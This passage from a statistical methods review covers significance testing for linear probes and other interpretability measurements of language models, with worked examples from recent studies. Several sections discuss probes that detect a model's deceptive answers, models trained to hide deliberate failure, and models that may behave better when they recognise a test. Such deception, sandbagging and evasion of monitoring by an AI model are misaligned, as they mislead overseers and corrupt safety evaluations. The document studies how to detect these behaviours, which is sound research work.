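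They shuffled the labels within each protein, so every protein kept its own number of pocket residues. Shuffling across proteins would have changed those numbers too, which they argue would have set the threshold too low. They refitted the whole pipeline 100 times at each of 48 layers, using the same shuffles at every layer. Each layer's threshold was the 96th lowest of its 100 null results, which a new null result would exceed with a probability of at most 5/101.

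Using the same shuffles at every layer also let them check a rule for deciding where in the network a signal first appears. They compared each shuffled run with thresholds built from the other 99. About 70 per cent of the shuffled runs exceeded the threshold at one or more layers. Requiring three consecutive layers to exceed their thresholds reduced the false-positive rate to between 12 and 17 per cent, and requiring five reduced it to between 4 and 7 per cent. If the 48 layers were independent, three in a row would exceed their thresholds by chance only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so a researcher who shuffled separately at each layer would have greatly underestimated the three-layer rule's false-positive rate. With the real labels, every layer exceeded its threshold in all four groups of proteins, so the rule always placed the start of the signal at the first layer and could not distinguish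 the groups.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues reached the resolution limit when they compared the groups using 2,000 bootstrap resamples. Seven of their 18 p-values equaled 1/2,001, the lowest possible. The Holm correction, a stepwise version of Bonferroni, raised these to 0.009, which is still significant at the 0.05 level. With 200 resamples, the same correction would have given 0.09.

### A formula that fails under cross-validation

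The formula for the standard deviation of a chance AUROC avoids repeating the whole pipeline hundreds of times, which can be slow, but it assumes a fixed probe and separate test statements. In cross-validation, each statement's score comes from a probe fitted on the labels of other statements in the same test, so the scores and labels are no longer independent.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured how much this matters for probes trained to tell from a language model's activations which demographic group a sentence referred to. They repeated five-fold cross-validation with five random splits and averaged the results, then ran the same pipeline on pure noise, 1,000 times in most settings. The average AUROC on noise was close to 0.5, but its standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's value. At a ratio of 1.31, the usual one-sided cut-off of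 1.645 standard deviations, calculated from the formula, is only 1.26 actual standard deviations above the mean, so noise exceeds it about 10 per cent of the time instead of 5. They measured false-positive rates of 6.7 to 11 per cent.

An earlier version of the test treated the five splits as independent samples and divided the standard deviation by √5. Its false-positive rate on noise was 22 to 32 per cent, because the splits all drew on the same sentences and so were not independent.

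Hai and Li multiplied the formula's standard deviation by 1.4, slightly more than the largest inflation they had measured. This reduced the false-positive rate to between 1.7 and 4.1 per cent. In one set of 216 tests on real models, the correction removed 14 of 176 detections, all from datasets where at most a tenth of the sentences mentioned a group. The multiplier is specific to their pipeline. When they sampled more sentences than they had, so that some appeared twice, the inflation reached 1.92 and the corrected test still gave 12 per cent false positives. A researcher with different folds or a different classifier would have to measure the inflation again, or use a permutation test, which accounts for it automatically.

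### A statistic that was larger for random labels

Shuffling can also reveal that the statistic is badly chosen. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They looked for features of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, that were more active when it answered introspective questions in philosophical vocabulary than when it gave recipes or explained car repairs. When the largest difference in average activation among some 32,000 features was divided by the standard deviation of the differences across all features, the resulting statistic was larger for random labels than for real ones.

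This happened because shuffling shrinks the divisor as well as the difference. Suppose the largest real difference is 30 and the standard deviation across features is 3, so the statistic is 10. After shuffling, the largest difference might be 1.4 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the statistic rises to 14. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore used the largest raw difference. It was 31.55 for the real labels and averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles, none of which reached the real value. Standardising does no harm if every run uses the same divisor.

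Their null is easier to beat than the ratio of 22 to 1 suggests. The model gave 100 responses to each of 40 prompts, and they shuffled the responses individually. Keeping each prompt's responses together during the shuffle would have given a wider null distribution. Beating their null also shows only that some feature responds differently to philosophical answers and to recipes, which is to be expected.

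The shuffles also do not repeat the choice to change the statistic because of its results, but the gap here is too wide for that to matter.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

A small p-value against shuffled labels is evidence that the labels are related to the activations. Other claims need other nulls.

| Null | What the researcher randomises | What a score well above it supports |
|---|---|---|
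| Shuffled labels | The link between statements and labels | The activations contain information related to the labels. |
| Control task | The label of each word, which then stays fixed | The probe is doing more than memorising words. |
| Untrained network | The network's weights | Training made the property easier to read. |
| Random direction or subspace | The direction or subspace | The chosen one differs from an arbitrary one. |

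Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to find out how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. For the truth probe, the researcher could give each city a random label and use that label for every statement about the city, in both the training and the test set. The labels have no meaning, but a probe can predict them on new statements if it has memorised the cities. Shuffled labels do not measure this ability, because statements about the same city then have unrelated labels. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

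selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 0.92 on the real task and 0.88 on the control task has a selectivity of only 0.04, so its high score on the real task is poor evidence that the activations represent truth in general. A simpler probe that scores 0.88 and 0.60 has a selectivity of 0.28 and is more convincing, despite its lower score on the real task. But a high control score shows only that the probe could have memorised the answers. The researcher can check whether it did by grouping the train-test split by city.

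An untrained network is a null for claims about what a model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues for this null by analogy with a well-known demonstration from brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses of the time found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because they did not correct for the number of voxels tested. With 100,000 voxels and a threshold of p < 0.001, about 100 would pass by chance.

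Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance under cross-validation.

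The salmon is a better comparison for the correlations than for the probe. About one component in 20 would pass that threshold by chance, as the voxels did. Cross-validation guards against such accidents, so the probe's accuracy probably has another source. An untrained network's activations still depend on its input, whereas a dead salmon's brain contains no information about the photographs. "Wonderful" and "awful" produce different activations, so the probe can learn which words go with good reviews. Shuffling the labels would not expose this, because the information is in the activations, even though the weights are random and training did not put it there.

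In their appendix, Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a test. They apply the same method to the trained network and to B networks with random weights, count how many random networks (b) score at least as high as the trained one, and compute p = (b + 1) / (B + 1). They try this on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each.

In the sentiment task, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks, though the gap widened in the later layers. On parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common tag. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small language model. To test what the layers add to the learned token embeddings,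 the vectors assigned to words and word pieces before the first layer, they randomised the layers but kept the embeddings. The final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper describes a change in the variance explained from 0.12 to 0.38 as a decrease.

Twenty networks are too few for a sensitive test. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer has to beat all 20 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. After a Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers, no layer could be significant with fewer than 239 networks. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing. A probe that fails the test can still flag negative reviews using information that an untrained network would also pass on, but a researcher cannot use it to claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

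Méloux and colleagues also list random rotations of the activations as a possible null, but this would not work for a difference-of-means probe. Rotating the activations rotates the fitted direction in the same way, so every score w · h stays the same and the null results equal the real one.

### Random directions and subspaces

Suppose the researcher has a subspace for truth and another for certainty, and wants to know whether they overlap more than chance would predict. With perpendicular directions u₁, …, uₖ of length one in the first and v₁, …, vᵣ in the second, the squared overlap is

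overlap = sum over all i and j of (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

The overlap ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to the smaller of k and r when one subspace contains the other. If the subspaces are random, each term averages 1/d, because the squared components of a unit vector along d perpendicular directions add up to 1. There are kr terms, so the expected overlap is kr/d. For k = r = 10 and d = 4,096, this is 100/4,096, or about 0.024. An overlap of 0.5 would be about 20 times the value expected by chance.

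This null is too easy to beat, because it assumes that all directions are equally likely, and fitted directions are not. A difference-of-means direction is a weighted sum of activations, so it leans towards the directions along which activations vary most, even when the labels are meaningless. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal components, two directions fitted to unrelated random labels have an expected squared cosine of about 1/D, where

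D = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

D equals d if the variances are equal. But if ten components share half the variance equally and the other 4,086 share the rest, D is only 40, and the expected squared cosine is about 100 times higher than the flat null predicts. For two subspaces each spanned by ten such directions, the expected overlap rises from 0.024 to about 1.5. The researcher's overlap of 0.5 would then be lower than meaningless labels typically produce.

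Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used the flat null in a study of how three language models do two-digit addition and multiplication. For each of 108 concepts, such as the units digit of the answer or the carry, they averaged the activations for each value and found the directions along which these averages varied most. They kept the leading directions whose variation exceeded the 99th percentile of 1,000 label shuffles, a median of nine. Of their 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, 1,445 passed this test, whereas about 16 (1 per cent) would be expected to pass if no concept were present.

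To compare two concepts, they measured the smallest principal angle between their subspaces, which is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. They counted the concepts as overlapping if this angle was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same ranks. By this test, 78 to 91 per cent of concept pairs overlapped, depending on the model and task.

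For two random subspaces of rank ten, the fifth percentile is about 84 degrees, so a pair counts as overlapping once the angle falls below about 74. Uneven variance alone could push the angle below that threshold. In the example with D = 40, an overlap of 1.5 spread over ten principal angles means an average squared cosine of 0.15, so the smallest angle would be 67 degrees or less. The variance in these models is uneven. In the addition data, Kumar and colleagues found that the largest variance outside a concept's subspace was on average six to eight times what equal noise in every direction would produce. Hai and Li also report that real activations depart strongly from equal variance, and they blame this for the failure of a measure they had hoped would predict probe performance without labels.

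Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap also follows from arithmetic. In 23 × 17, the product of the units digits is 21, so the units digit of the answer must be 1. The average activation for each units digit of the answer is therefore a weighted mean of the averages for the products that end in that digit. This places the answer digit's subspace inside the span of the product averages, whatever the model computes.

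A better null comes from shuffling the labels and refitting both subspaces at their original ranks. Shuffling the two sets of labels together, so that each problem keeps its pair of values, preserves the uneven variance and any arithmetic relation between the concepts. The overlap between the refitted subspaces then estimates how much overlap the fitting would produce by itself. A researcher with no labels to shuffle can draw random directions with the covariance of the activations by centring the activations and summing them with random normal weights. This covariance includes any variation due to the concept itself, so the observed overlap must be slightly larger to exceed the null.

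Interventions raise the same problem. Kumar and colleagues removed each concept's subspace from the activations, then removed five random subspaces of equal rank and compared the damage. A random subspace of rank nine contains on average only 0.2 per cent of the activations' variance, so removing it barely changes them. A fitted subspace that contains much more variance could do more damage for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would use subspaces that contain a similar share of the variance.

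Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B by adding a vector to its activations as it generated text. To match the size of the disturbance, they scaled a combination of three features and 50 random directions so that both made the activations about 1.5 times as long, with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the originals. Subtracting the three features produced nonsensical placeholder text in 7 of 72 responses, against 6 of 2,400 for the random directions, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the damage. But the random directions were equally likely to point anywhere, and the network may be less sensitive to directions along which its activations hardly vary. Directions fitted to shuffled labels and scaled to the same length would be a stricter control.

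## Setting thresholds and rules for a verdict

Even with a null distribution, the researcher has to decide in advance how high a score must be to support a claim, and what to conclude if the tests disagree.

### Three kinds of threshold

| Threshold | Question it answers | In the truth study | Where the number can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null quantile | Could chance have produced this score? | An AUROC of about 0.60, for p < 0.01 | The null distribution and the false-positive rate she accepts |
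| Smallest effect worth claiming | Is the score high enough to matter? | An AUROC of 0.70 | The cost of errors, a simpler method's score or an earlier study |
| Operating point | Which statements should the probe flag? | A cut-off on the score s(h) | The rate of false alarms a user can tolerate |

The null quantile falls as the sample grows, so a probe can exceed it with an effect too small to be worth claiming. With 10,000 statements of each class, an AUROC of 0.51 would have p < 0.01, but the probe would be of little use. The choice of operating point does not affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank against one another.

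The cost of errors can fix an operating point directly. If missing a false statement costs the researcher nine times as much as a false alarm, she should flag any statement whose probability of being false exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

This requires probabilities, so she must first use labelled statements to convert the probe's raw scores. She can then work out how accurate the probe must be before using it costs less than checking every statement by hand. That threshold justifies her choice of the smallest effect that matters.

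A pilot is more useful for estimating how much scores vary than for deciding what is worth claiming. She can't tell from her pilot's AUROC of 0.68 whether that score would be useful. An earlier study's score is a natural benchmark, but published scores tend to be inflated, as Yarkoni calculated for correlations, so an unbiased replication may fall short of it. If she has no reason for setting the threshold at 0.70, the p-value is still valid, but the difference between "supported" and "weakly supported" is only a convention.

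Tuning a cut-off on the test data inflates the result even when the probe is fixed. Suppose the scores are noise and a researcher picks the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy on the test data. The median balanced accuracy is then 0.54 instead of 0.50 with 100 test statements per class, and about 0.58 with 20 per class.

### Operating points on new data

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that linear probes caught at least 96 per cent of a language model's deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Their paper described averaging the probe's scores over each answer's tokens and setting the cut-off so that 1 per cent of ordinary answers exceeded it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the result only by following the released code, which instead set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across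 all the ordinary answers. When they set the cut-off as the paper described, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

The fall means that the pooled cut-off was too low, so it flagged more than 1 per cent of the ordinary answers. Short answers could cause this. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each and score low, while the other two have five tokens each and score high. The two short answers contain only 0.05 per cent of the tokens, so they barely affect the pooled percentile, but both exceed the cut-off, which makes the false-positive rate 2 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as using a different layer, could change the detection rate a lot at a given false-positive rate.

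Cooney and colleagues then tested this kind of probe on models they had trained to hide something, such as deliberate failure at mathematics. They fitted a new probe for each model and set its cut-off so that it flagged 1 per cent of ordinary answers. When they prompted models to lie, the median balanced accuracy was 0.85 and the AUROC was 0.91. On the trained models, these fell to 0.52 and 0.75.

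An AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, so the probe still scored many lies higher than honest answers. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, the best cut-off would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, and a cut-off with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would give 0.54. By this estimate, about half of the fall from 0.85 comes from poorer ranking and half from the cut-off. The trained models' lies were also of a different kind from the prompted ones. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to keep one of the same secrets, without training it to, the probe again did little better than chance, so training was not the only cause.

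A threshold can also fail because the harmless data change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a linear probe's threshold to flag 5 per cent of curated harmless prompts, but it flagged 19.8 per cent of harmless prompts from real users.

Even when the data do not change, sampling error can put a cut-off in the wrong place. If the truth researcher wants to accept only 1 per cent of false statements as true, she might set the cut-off at the second-highest score among 200 false ones. Her false-positive rate on new statements will then be 1 per cent on average, but for 95 per cent of such samples it will fall anywhere between about 0.1 and 2.8 per cent. With 2,000 false statements and the 20th-highest score, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent. She also has to consider how rare the target is. Among 100,000 answers that include 100 lies, a detector with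 a false-positive rate of 1 per cent wrongly flags about 1,000 honest answers, whether it catches 96 of the lies or 73.

### A cut-off carried to another model

Thresholds inside a mechanistic claim can fail to transfer too. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads, the parts of a transformer that help it continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier B. Xu measured each head's selectivity as

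selectivity = attention to the target position / attention it would get if spread evenly

and counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity was at least 50. The number came from Pythia 410M, where removing every head above it drove performance on the repeated-pattern task to zero. On that model, the finding that these heads are jointly necessary follows from how Xu chose the cut-off. On other models it could fail.

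Xu applied the same selectivity cut-off of 50 to three larger models and later checked it by trying cut-offs from 2 to 100 on each. In OLMoE 1B-7B, 50 was about right, and in OLMo 1B, two heads with selectivities of at least 100 were enough. In Pythia 1B, the full causal circuit had six heads with selectivities of at least 30. The cut-off of 50 included only three of them, but removing those three still produced 94 per cent of the effect.

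Missing these heads is therefore a minor problem if the claim is about the circuit's overall effect, but a serious one if it is about which heads belong to the circuit. The evidence for these heads is also weak. Pythia 1B's baseline score was 4.05 per cent, or 81 correct answers in Xu's batch of 2,000 sequences, so the remaining 6 per cent of the effect amounts to about five sequences.

Xu also estimated a noise floor for each model by measuring selectivity for random target positions 500 times and taking the 99th percentile. A selectivity of 2 exceeded this floor in every model, so a head can be clearly distinguishable from chance and still have a selectivity 25 times too low to count as part of the circuit. For a new model, a researcher can commit to repeating the procedure that produced the cut-off rather than reusing the number, with separate data for setting the cut-off and testing the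 claim.

### An effect that is detectable but too small

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) committed to separate rules for detecting an effect and for judging its size. The study tested whether language models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

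In one test, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether it would give the answer or abstain. Moon calls this a probe, but it is a set of prompts, not a classifier fitted to activations. If the stated probability is 70 per cent, the model should answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. At 95 per cent, the model should answer in both cases. Moon calculated how much more willing the model was to answer at t = 0.5 than at t = 0.9, both where the rule requires different decisions and where it requires the same one. The test statistic was the first difference minus the second, which is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores t.

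Across 12 versions of four open models, the average was 0.037, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.034 to 0.039 and p < 0.001. Under Moon's rule for practical size, an average of at least 0.30 was a "clear yes" and an upper bound below 0.10 was a "clear no". The models' decisions responded to t, but so weakly that the verdict was "clear no". The verdict does not depend much on Moon's choice of 0.10, since any limit above 0.039 would give the same result.

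The limit of 0.30 is more debatable. Moon calculates that a model that switched gradually, but at the right thresholds, could score 0.22, which falls between the two bands. The average also depends on the setting, rising to 0.182 when Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice abstractly. Outsiders cannot confirm that the bands predate this result, because the only external timestamp is from after Moon had collected the responses to this test.

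A plan must also specify whether the estimate or its whole interval has to meet the threshold. Moon measured how many more correct answers the models withheld than they would have by abstaining on the answers they rated least likely to be right. The estimate was 0.068, with an interval from 0.012 to 0.122. This passed under a rule that required only the estimate to reach 0.05, but was "in between" under a stricter rule that also required the lower bound to reach 0.05.

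### Requiring any test to pass, or all of them

Suppose the truth researcher tests her probe on four new topics, using independent one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. Her error rate depends on how many of the four tests the probe must pass.

| Rule | Chance of passing if no effect is real | Chance of passing if all four are real and each test has 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passes | 18.5% | 99.8% |
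| At least one passes at the 1.25% level | 4.9% | 97.4% |
| At least three pass | 0.05% | 81.9% |
| All four pass | 0.0006% | 41.0% |

She needs a correction for multiple tests if she wants to claim that truth is readable on at least one topic, but not if she wants to claim that it is readable on all four. If any topic lacks the effect, its test passes at most 5 per cent of the time, so she would wrongly claim all four at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever happens on the others. The figure of 0.0006 per cent is misleading because it assumes that all four effects are absent. If three are strong and one is absent, the error rate is close to 5 per cent. Moon hypothesised that all 12 model versions would score worse than if they had always abstained. Each version had to pass separately, and all 12 did.

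The researcher may also want a verdict on each topic while keeping the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent. Holm's correction does this:

1. Put the m p-values in order, from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its level. That test and all the later ones fail.

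If four tests give p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.200, Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three pass. A Bonferroni correction would use 0.0125 for all four, and only the first would pass.

Holm's gain doesn't raise the limit on the chance of any false positive, which stays at 5 per cent. Suppose k of the m effects are absent. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least k tests remain, so the threshold for that test is at most 0.05/k. A false positive therefore occurs only if at least one of the k absent effects has a p-value of at most 0.05/k, and the chance of that is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5 per cent. The argument doesn't assume that the tests are independent, so it also holds for neighbouring layers.

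### Power and the verdicts short of success

A test's power is the chance that it passes when the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent and calculate the smallest effect that a test would detect that often:

minimum detectable effect = (z for the significance level + z for the power) × standard error

For the chemistry test, the minimum detectable AUROC is 0.5 + (2.33 + 0.84) × 0.041, or 0.63, if the statements are independent. That is below the 0.70 she wants to claim. But her plan also requires the measured AUROC to reach 0.70, and a probe needs a true AUROC of about 0.73 to do that 80 per cent of the time. With only 20 statements per class, the minimum detectable AUROC would be 0.79, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.70 would fail the significance test more than half the time.

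Suppose she measures 0.56. With 100 statements per class, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.64, which excludes 0.70. The test has failed, and the result is evidence against an effect of the size she cares about. With 20 per class, the interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.74, so the probe could be useless or good enough, and the result is inconclusive. Under her plan, both results count as "not supported". That verdict would be more informative if she reserved it for intervals entirely below 0.70 and called the others inconclusive.

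Moon makes this distinction when comparing two ways of getting a model to abstain. The first added a line to the prompt limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", and the second withheld the answer unless the model's recalibrated confidence exceeded a threshold t. At t = 0.75, the second method scored 0.004 points more per question, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.010. The difference is small, but the second method scored only 0.012 points more than always abstaining, so an advantage of 0.010 would be most of that gain. Moon had not set a margin for calling the methods equivalent, and treated the comparison as inconclusive.

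Some tests produce no verdict because the conditions for running them never arise. Moon made two predictions about how training would affect OLMo 3, one to apply if the scoring-rule test gave a "clear yes" and the other if it gave a "clear no". The model scored 0.093, with an upper bound of 0.108, which fell between the two bands, so neither prediction applied and Moon counted neither as right or wrong. Moon could have avoided this gap by also making a prediction for the middle band. Similarly, Shi and colleagues did not run their planned test because their estimators failed a preliminary check. An unscored prediction is not evidence for or against the hypothesis, but readers need to know about it, because a plan with many conditions can leave few results that would count as failures.

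### Whether numerical bars make failures informative

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that fixed thresholds make failures more useful. It proposes that transformers trained from different random starting points compute the same function in internal coordinates that differ by a random rotation. McCann first studied a small network that tracks nested brackets and judged an explanation of how it works against four "bars".

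| Bar | Requirement | Result on the original network | Result on four retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Average divergence between output probabilities below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.000190 (three pass) |
| Parametric | Largest mean squared difference between weights below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Causal | Correlation between predicted and measured patching effects above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
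| Predictive | Correlation between predicted and measured ablation losses above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as the causal bar |

McCann argues that setting a threshold beforehand stops researchers from quietly weakening a claim that misses it, because the claim "has failed in a specific way". McCann credits the thresholds with three findings: that a common shortcut for predicting patching effects is unreliable, that the networks differ by a rotation, and that no joint alignment of weights and activations meets the parametric threshold. McCann calls the thresholds pre-registered but names no registry or outside timestamp, so readers have only McCann's word that they were set in advance.

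Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates the effect of replacing an activation from the gradient at a single point. In five networks, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59. This failure is informative, but a threshold of 0.6 would have given the same verdict as 0.99. McCann then kept the thresholds fixed but replaced attribution patching with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along the whole path from the replacement activation to the original one. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this sum equals the change in output being predicted, so the correlation has to be almost 1 and the test cannot fail. McCann says the passes on the original network are therefore trivial. The parametric result of zero is also trivial, because McCann used the trained network itself as the account to compare it with.

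Only the behavioural bar was a real test on the original network, and the network missed it by a factor of 1.74. McCann reports the number but calls it a "near-miss", a category that the bar was supposed to rule out. The appendix lists it as a failure, along with the results for the other four networks, which missed by factors of up to 4.4. The bar's exact value is hard to defend, because a deliberately damaged copy of the network scored about 1,000 times worse than the real one, and many higher bars would also have separated the two.

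McCann also changed the training procedure because the original one would have made the behavioural threshold impossible to meet. McCann calls this the project's only deviation from an earlier position paper, but elsewhere describes changing the predictor, replacing the planned hand-written account and using a tenth of the planned test samples.

The comparisons with retrained networks support McCann's argument better, because they could have either passed or failed. Their failures conflicted with a popular similarity measure, on which 98 per cent of the networks' features matched, and this conflict led McCann to the rotation hypothesis. The evidence for that hypothesis came from a test separate from the four bars. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would, but after a single fitted rotation it worked almost as well as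 on its own network. Correlations of 0.52 to 0.69 would have been a reason to investigate even without a bar at 0.99.

The claim about joint alignment shows that a failure can be numerically clear and still have an uncertain cause. McCann searched for a rotation that would align both weights and activations by minimising

(1 − λ) × weight mismatch + λ × activation mismatch

With λ = 0, which counts only the weights, the best result missed the parametric bar by a factor of about 280. McCann also tried λ = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and both the weight and activation mismatches were worse at each. But at 10 and 100 the coefficient on the weight mismatch is negative, so the formula as printed rewards a larger weight mismatch. At λ = 1 only the activations count, and the best rotation for them has an exact solution, which McCann uses elsewhere in the paper. A search that matches activations worse at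 λ = 1 than at λ = 0 has therefore failed to find that solution. The networks missed the bar, but perhaps partly because of the search, so the result does not show that no alignment could clear it.

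## Prompt and pipeline choices a plan can leave open

The truth researcher's plan specifies a model, a rule for choosing the layer, a test statistic and a threshold, but not whether her statements end with a full stop. Her probe uses the activation at the last token, which is the same in every statement if they all end with a full stop, and otherwise is the end of a word such as "metal" or "gas". Both versions follow the plan, but their AUROCs could differ. Choosing between them after seeing both scores would be a forking path. If she never notices the choice, she has done nothing wrong, but her result may hold for only one version without anyone knowing.

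### One concept in 36 wordings

Some researchers use probes to find out whether a language model can tell when it is being tested, because a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use would make safety evaluations misleading. They usually compute a difference-of-means direction between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that resemble ordinary use, or deployment. They measure how well this direction separates other evaluation and deployment prompts, and use the scores to compare models. The method does not specify how to word the announcement. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording matters.

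Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings. One evaluation framing, for example, told the model that human supervisors were watching the session, and one deployment framing told it that it was chatting privately with an ordinary person. Combining them gave 36 pairs. Noël put identical task text inside every framing, so only the framing could make the directions differ. Each direction's score was its largest distance from chance at any layer, on 400 prompts from an existing dataset:

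score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

The main analysis used four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. These three pairs all use the framing about supervisors:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
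| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 of these pairs, the correlation between size and awareness of evaluation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. A researcher who had written only one pair could have reported that awareness rises with size, falls with size or is unrelated to it.

With four models and no real trend, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely if the scores are normally distributed, so 36 unrelated sets of scores would typically cover about that range. Noël accepts that the changes of sign prove little by themselves, and tested whether each pair's trend was repeatable by splitting the 400 scoring prompts in half. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set. The trends are therefore not an accident of the scoring prompts, but they could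 still be peculiar to these four models.

Noël ran the same design on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. The sign of the correlation varied again, but it was positive for 67 per cent of the pairs on Qwen3 and 83 per cent on OLMo-2. Using a single wording would be less misleading on these models, but it would still give a negative correlation about a third of the time on Qwen3 and a sixth of the time on OLMo-2.

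The directions also depended on the wording. Because the evaluation and deployment prompts contain the same tasks, subtracting their averages removes most of what the tasks contribute and leaves the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. Noël attributes about 27 per cent of the variance in the directions to something common to all the framings, 40 per cent to the evaluation framing and 32 per cent to the deployment framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 between directions with no framing in common, which is lower than 0.37 because that average includes directions that share one.

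A researcher who tested her direction by splitting her tasks in half would therefore have found it almost perfectly stable. Using more varied prompts makes this check harder to pass. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each matched for style, length and topic, and tested it on four separate datasets. Testing on separate data guards against data circularity, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different 16 pairs.

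### Why more test prompts do not help

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory for measurements that vary with the conditions in which they are taken, such as exam marks, which depend on the question and the examiner. The theory calls these conditions facets and divides the variance in scores among the thing measured, the facets and their interactions. Noël treats the model as the thing measured, and the wording and the scoring prompts as facets.

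The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance relevant to comparing models that comes from lasting differences between them. For k wordings and n blocks of scoring prompts, it is

coefficient = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wording)/k + V(model × prompts)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

The term V(model × wording) measures how far different wordings favour different models. A wording that raises every model's score equally doesn't add to this term, since it leaves the comparison unchanged. Researchers conventionally want a coefficient of at least 0.80.

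In the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in scores, and the coefficient for one wording and one block of prompts was 0.018. If V(model) is set at 1, Noël's figures imply about 47 for model × wording, 3.4 for model × prompts and 5 for the rest. With one wording and unlimited scoring prompts, the coefficient rises only to 1/(1 + 47), or 0.021. Extra prompts give a more precise estimate of how each model responds to that one wording, but the models would still rank differently under another wording. Adding wordings reduces the model × wording term, which is the largest. With unlimited wordings and Noël's four blocks of prompts, the coefficient would be about 0.54.

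With these variances, reaching 0.80 would take about 190 wordings, even with unlimited scoring prompts. Noël suggests about nine, assuming that the models differ as much as their published scores, which span a range of 0.102. That range includes the effect of wording, and after Noël averaged over wordings, the range was only 0.023, so nine is optimistic for these models. It may be reasonable for others, since the variances Noël measured on OLMo-2 give ten.

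Four models are too few to estimate the shares of variance precisely. The model's share was 3.2 per cent on Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent on OLMo-2. A small share can also mean that the models are alike, and four sizes from one family may not differ much in how well they recognise a test. But wording interacted with the model more strongly than the scoring prompts did in all three families, so the advice to add wordings before scoring prompts is better supported than any single estimate.

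The 36 pairs come from only 12 framings, so they are not independent wordings. Treating them as independent raised the coefficient for Noël's full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

### Processing steps that descriptions omit

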